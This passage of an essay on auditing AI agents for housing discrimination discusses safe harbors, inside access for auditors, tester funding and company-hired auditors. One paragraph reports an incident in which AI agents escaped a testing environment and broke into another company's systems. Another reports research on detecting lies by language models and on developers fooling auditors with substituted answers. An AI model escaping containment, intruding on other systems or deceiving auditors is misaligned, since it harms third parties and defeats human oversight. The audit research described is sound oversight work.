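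HackerOne's definition of good faith causes two more difficulties. A fair housing group that wants to protect renters may also want to sue, and a landlord could argue that it wasn't using the results "primarily" for safety. The statement also gives "withholding findings unless payment is provided" as an example of conduct that may fall outside the definition. This would rightly exclude someone who keeps a fault secret until the company pays, but it should not exclude a group that discloses everything and then seeks damages for the people the fault has harmed.

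No company can promise immunity from prosecution. Longpre and colleagues point out that producing some content, especially images, can be a crime whatever the purpose, and that legislators may need to exempt testers.

### When several companies share one agent

A safe harbor works best when one company owns the whole system. HackerOne's statement covers only systems that the company adopting it owns or controls, and it explicitly does not bind other companies. If a landlord adopts it, but a software firm runs the landlord's leasing assistant on a third company's model, the landlord can promise not to sue over questions asked on its own website. It can't promise that the software firm won't sue, or that the model's developer won't object to jailbreaks.

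A promise from the developer alone would still leave the landlord free to sue, and the landlord has the strongest reason to resent the test. The tester reaches the model through the landlord's website and may never have dealt with the developer. Adversarial probes could also interrupt service, because the developer may see them as coming from the software firm's account. If it suspends that account, every building that uses the assistant loses service, and real renters can't get answers.

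Developers are in the best position to close this gap. They could require software firms and landlords that use their models to accept ordinary-request tests, just as they already pass on rules about misuse. For adversarial tests, the software firm could offer a separate copy of the assistant that holds no tenants' data.

### Inside access or a surprise visit

A company can go beyond tolerating tests by opening its records to an auditor. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors regularly check the leading developers' claims about safety and security, using internal documents, staff interviews and the models themselves. They define four levels of assurance and regard the lowest as the best of current practice, though auditors at that level still rely heavily on what the company provides. The highest level would let auditors rule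 out significant deception, but it is not yet feasible.

An auditor with this access can learn things that no customer could, such as whether managers knew about a fault or whether the company is using a dangerous model it has not released. Working in a controlled setting also protects bystanders. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that developers who grant such access today can heavily influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

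In 2026, outside researchers investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that this was the only outside investigation, and that three researchers carried it out over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Having permission let the researchers learn far more about the break-in than they could have without it, but the conditions kept them from freely following the evidence.

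Goyal and colleagues also measured how much inside access improves an audit. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying their size, the number of queries they could use and how much of the system they could access. The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, across 1,650 simple models with known gaps. For the larger auditors, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which an outsider can also observe.

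The second task was to catch a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The auditor's score was the chance that it would rate a random fake answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. An auditor that saw only the model's final prediction scored 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries it had. With access to all the internal layers, the score averaged about 0.7, which is still far from reliable.

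The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. An auditor with access to one internal layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 of an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. An auditor with both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. But even with full access and the most data, the average score fell to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in the training data.

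The models in the first two tasks had just five inputs each, so the exact figures are weak evidence about a commercial leasing assistant. The contrast between the tasks is still useful. To find out whether renters with Black-sounding names get worse service, a group gains more from extra conversations than from access to the model's internals. A company can easily fool a known auditor who can't see inside the system by substituting answers. It can't prepare special answers for an unannounced tester it takes for an ordinary renter, but the tester loses that protection if the company recognizes the test.

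The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers data for studying risks to society, and to let qualifying researchers use data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. These duties do not apply to an ordinary landlord's leasing assistant, and they do not give researchers permission to pose as customers.

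A company can also consent to surprise tests. It can announce that anyone may send its agent ordinary requests under an invented name, as long as they stay within a stated number of requests and don't complete a booking. It can also promise not to sue testers or close their accounts for this. The company wouldn't know who was testing or when, so testers would still see what customers see. Companies with something to hide are the least likely to offer this, so a refusal can't by itself make an unannounced test illegitimate.

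## Who funds, trains and checks the testers

Even when a company welcomes surprise tests, someone has to run them and pay for them. In housing, the federal government has helped pay through the Fair Housing Initiatives Program. Congress created the program in 1987 as a temporary way to fund private nonprofits that help enforce the Fair Housing Act, and made it permanent in 1992.

HUD's *Expanding the Fair Housing Testing Pool for FHIP and FHAP Funded Entities* (2024) recounts that the program's first rules allowed testing only in response to a "bona fide allegation" of discrimination. Renters who don't recognize a polite lie have nothing to allege, so this limit kept funded testers from investigating the discrimination that is hardest to see. HUD left the limit out of the permanent rules it issued in 1995.

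Under the current rules, in eCFR's *Fair Housing Initiatives Program*, a group can get a grant for investigating landlords only if it has at least a year's experience of taking complaints, investigating them, testing, and winning money or other relief through lawsuits or settlements. The people who run a test therefore tend to know how to turn the result into a case.

The Justice Department runs a separate testing program that these rules don't cover. It doesn't need grants, but its work depends on whether the administration wants to bring such cases.

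### Who may test with federal money

HUD attaches conditions to the tests it pays for. It explains them only in general terms, as a way to keep testers objective, credible and well qualified, but the danger behind each one is easy to guess:

| Condition | What it guards against | Nearest equivalent for an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have training or experience in testing | Careless work that nobody can rely on | Someone first tries the script on a system with known faults |
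| No economic interest in the outcome | Inventing or exaggerating a fault for profit | No bonus for each fault, and no bet against the company's shares |
| Not a relative of anyone in the case | Family loyalty | The same |
| No job or other affiliation with the target in the past year | A grudge, or a wish to protect a former employer | No recent work for the developer or the deployer |
| Not a licensed competitor in real estate | Sabotage of a rival | Not a rival developer or software firm |

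All the conditions except training also apply to the organization that runs the test. The ban on an economic interest doesn't take away anyone's right to recover damages for an injury. A tester can sue a landlord who lied to her, but her employer can't promise her $500 for every refusal she reports.

Until May 2024, HUD also barred testers who had been convicted of a felony, fraud or perjury. It had never explained the ban, but later presumed that the aim was to protect testers' credibility in court, because lawyers can use some convictions to attack a witness's honesty. HUD dropped the ban partly because recordings now often matter more than a tester's testimony, and partly because more landlords had begun checking criminal records. Few did in 1989, but 80% of large landlords in a 2005 survey did.

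A tester without a record can ask about a landlord's policy, but can't submit an application to see how the landlord applies that policy. A group needs a Black tester and a white tester with similar records to find out whether a landlord treats such applicants alike. The old condition may have protected testers' credibility, but it also ruled out that test. Requiring people who test AI agents to have a computer science degree, for example, could do similar damage, because the people who know how voucher holders write to landlords may not have one.

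### The fight over the grants

HUD used to award more than 100 grants at a time, each worth $75,000 to $425,000, according to lawyers for the groups (Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump overhaul of funding for fair housing groups*). In 2025 it tried to terminate existing grants, but a federal judge stopped it. HUD then withheld the money for fiscal year 2024, arguing that nobody could compel it to pay, and a judge rejected that argument. The administration requested no money for the program for 2026, but Congress funded it. Critics in Congress set out this history in a letter to HUD dated September 1, 2026, published by Rep. Al Green's office (2026).

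On July 2, 2026, HUD announced that it would spend $46 million of the $56 million for fiscal 2025 on just five grants, including $25 million for a law school. The other $10 million could go to a state or local agency. HUD would also exclude any organization that had received a grant for 2023 or 2024 from 2026 funding. The critics in Congress wrote that the law school was supposed to develop complaints against state and local governments, and accused HUD of turning the program into a fund for the administration's allies.

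HUD told the court that the changes were part of a large-scale modernization meant to broaden participation. It also claimed discretion to bar grantees from using the money to support "gender ideology" or "illegal immigration." Broader participation is a reasonable aim, since a program that keeps paying the same groups can become complacent, and HUD could pursue it by giving preference to new applicants. Replacing more than 100 grants with five would not broaden participation, and excluding every recent grantee would also remove most of the people who know how to run a test.

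On August 26, Judge Myong Joun in Boston blocked the 2025 plan because HUD had given no reasoned explanation for it. According to the letter, he also called HUD's reasons "pretextual" and ordered it to spend the 2025 money as it had spent the previous year's. Glover describes the plan as vacated, but the letter calls the order a temporary restraining order, which would be less final. As of September 1, the critics knew of no step HUD had taken to comply, and HUD had suggested it would appeal.

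The groups won in court each time but still lost money and time. The White House budget office released no 2026 money for fair housing work until July 28, nearly ten months into the fiscal year. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* says that the attempts to cut funding forced some groups to close temporarily and most to reduce their services.

According to the critics' letter, the groups handle more than 74% of the country's housing discrimination complaints. Private groups and the Justice Department together handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, down 13% from 24,001 in 2024. The drop could reflect less discrimination or the closure of offices that took complaints, and these totals can't show which. Outsiders can't update the 74% figure because HUD refused to give the Alliance its complaint data for 2025. The Alliance represents many of the groups and has an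 interest in the result, but it had published such figures since 1996, and HUD had always supplied its data. Brown (2026), in *Housing Discrimination Complaints Disappear from Federal Records as Enforcement Offices Lose Staff*, reports that the federal offices that might take over the groups' work have been shrinking.

The rules offer the groups only limited protection from their funder. One type of grant can't cover more than half of a group's yearly budget, but a group that suddenly loses half its budget may still have to close. No grantee can spend the money on lawsuits against the United States, so the groups had to use other funds to fight HUD. The Alliance also says the grants enable its members to supply complaint figures. Ending the grants would therefore weaken the records that could be used to measure the effects of the cuts.

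### What each kind of funder pays for

HUD's grants can pay for tests of an AI leasing assistant, because they fund investigations of illegal housing discrimination whether a person or a program answers the renter. No comparable federal program appears to exist for shopping agents or most other AI agents.

The government does test AI models itself. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that allow the Commerce Department to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These tests differ from the Justice Department's unannounced visits to landlords because the companies have agreed to them and officials mainly want to understand security risks before a model reaches the market.

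In August 2026 the White House declined to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing companies' new models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organization, called the decision "baffling" (Fortune, 2026). A landlord can read HUD's conditions and object that a tester broke them, but nobody outside the review process can do that with a secret framework. National security might still justify keeping some test questions secret.

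Without grants, testers of AI agents depend on other money, which affects what they look for. Suppose a leasing assistant gives slightly less helpful replies to renters with Black-sounding names, so that finding the gap takes more than a thousand conversations:

| Who pays | Would the tester look for this gap? | What could stop the finding from having an effect? |
|---|---|---|
| A government, through grants | Yes, if the grant allows tests without a complaint | Officials end the grant |
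| Defendants, through lawsuits and settlements | Only if the likely payment covers the cost | A private settlement keeps the finding secret |
| A news organization | Perhaps, but one shocking reply makes a better story | Reporters move on before anyone checks the repair |
| The tested company | Only if the contract asks for it | The company keeps the report to itself |

The four funders fail for different reasons, so a group with two or three of them is harder to silence. Money from a tested company is the exception, because it can discredit the rest of the group's work. If a group accuses one landlord while taking fees from a rival, the accused landlord's lawyer could use those fees to question the group's motives.

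### Auditors whom the company hires

Most new money for auditing AI may nonetheless come from the companies themselves. On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

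- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including the risk that they help with cyberattacks or weapons, or break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

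On December 3 the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have the board committees meet by then. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

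These auditors could not meet HUD's conditions for testers. An auditor on a company's payroll is affiliated with the target, and one who wants the contract renewed has an economic interest in the outcome. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a client and expects a harsh report to cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. An honest but harsh report would then cost the auditor $600,000 in expected fees for the following year alone.

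Companies pay their financial auditors too, and investors still rely on the results. But accountants work to published standards, and outside bodies can discipline them. The accord's board committee is a good idea taken from financial auditing, because an auditor who reports to independent directors has less reason to please the managers who built the model. A fixed contract of several years that the company could not cancel over an unwelcome finding would also help.

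Even an honest auditor under the accord would probably never test a leasing assistant for racial bias. The accord covers dangerous capabilities and the controls on them. It binds the six companies that signed it, but not a landlord who deploys an assistant built on one of their models.

### Certified outsiders

Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) sets out a plan by Deb Raji, a researcher on algorithmic accountability, to strengthen auditors who have no contract with the company they audit. A national system would collect reports of harm from AI to show which products need an audit first. An independent board would certify auditors, set standards and oversee their work. Regulators would then give certified auditors access to company data. Raji thought the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, could run much of this because it already had a database of incidents,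 a process for vetting auditors and the power to enforce the law.

This would give outsiders a legal right to the company's records, which neither a paired test nor a newspaper investigation can provide. Raji admitted that the field had no professional code of conduct and no agreed standard for a thorough audit. Five years later, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) still describes accreditation as nascent.

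Kim and colleagues also use "third party" much more loosely than Raji does, to mean people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. They would count an auditor hired under the accord, but Raji would not, because of the contract. A company that announces a "third-party audit" should therefore say who paid for it and who chose the questions.

Kim and colleagues propose a method for such audits, in which an assessor interviews everyone from managers to the people the system affects, then scores the system against a list of good practices. They tried it on a private firm's tool for labeling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and asked six experts for their views. An assessor could learn from such interviews who told an assistant to turn away voucher holders, which a tester can rarely learn from the chat. The trial doesn't show that better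 scores lead to better treatment of the public, and Kim and colleagues don't claim it does.

Officials who control a list of certified auditors can remove their critics from it, a risk that the fight over HUD's grants illustrates. Requiring certification only for access to private records would limit the damage, because anyone could still send an AI agent ordinary questions. Similarly, HUD's conditions apply only to tests that HUD pays for, so *Newsday* did not need HUD's approval to test real estate agents on Long Island.

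### From a finding to a repair

An audit doesn't fix anything by itself. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research that found AI audits rarely lead to accountability, partly because auditors concentrate on a model's outputs and learn little about the organization behind it. In housing, a finding can be published and lead to a complaint, a settlement, monitoring and a second test.

Publishing is the easiest step for AI testers, and many stop there. The researchers who tested Amazon's shopping assistant explained what was going wrong and how Amazon might correct it, but publishing a paper doesn't oblige Amazon to act. A company that fears bad publicity may act anyway, especially if the fault is embarrassing and cheap to fix.

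A complaint puts the finding before someone with the power to investigate. If a leasing assistant turns a renter away because of race, the renter can complain to HUD or a state civil rights agency. A shopper whose dialect an assistant misinterprets has no obvious agency to complain to, and it isn't clear that the company has broken any law. Raji's reporting system would at least give the shopper somewhere to send the complaint and let officials see whether hundreds of others had the same problem.

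A settlement then needs a defendant who can make the change. HUD's rules count both money and "affirmative relief, including the provision of housing" as successful results. A landlord using an AI agent may be able to change its instructions but not the model, so an agreement with the landlord alone may leave the fault in place. Harbor's settlement included the software firm and provided for monitoring of the landlord's voucher denials. Most AI audits don't lead to any monitoring requirement like this.

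AI audits most need the last step, a second test, because an update to the agent can bring back a fault that the company had repaired. They seldom include one. If the first test took 1,360 conversations, repeating it every month would take 16,320 a year. Few nonprofits will find a funder for the twelfth repetition, because only the first result was news. A settlement could make the company pay for these tests in advance, through a fund it doesn't control, and let the outside group choose the dates and write the questions.
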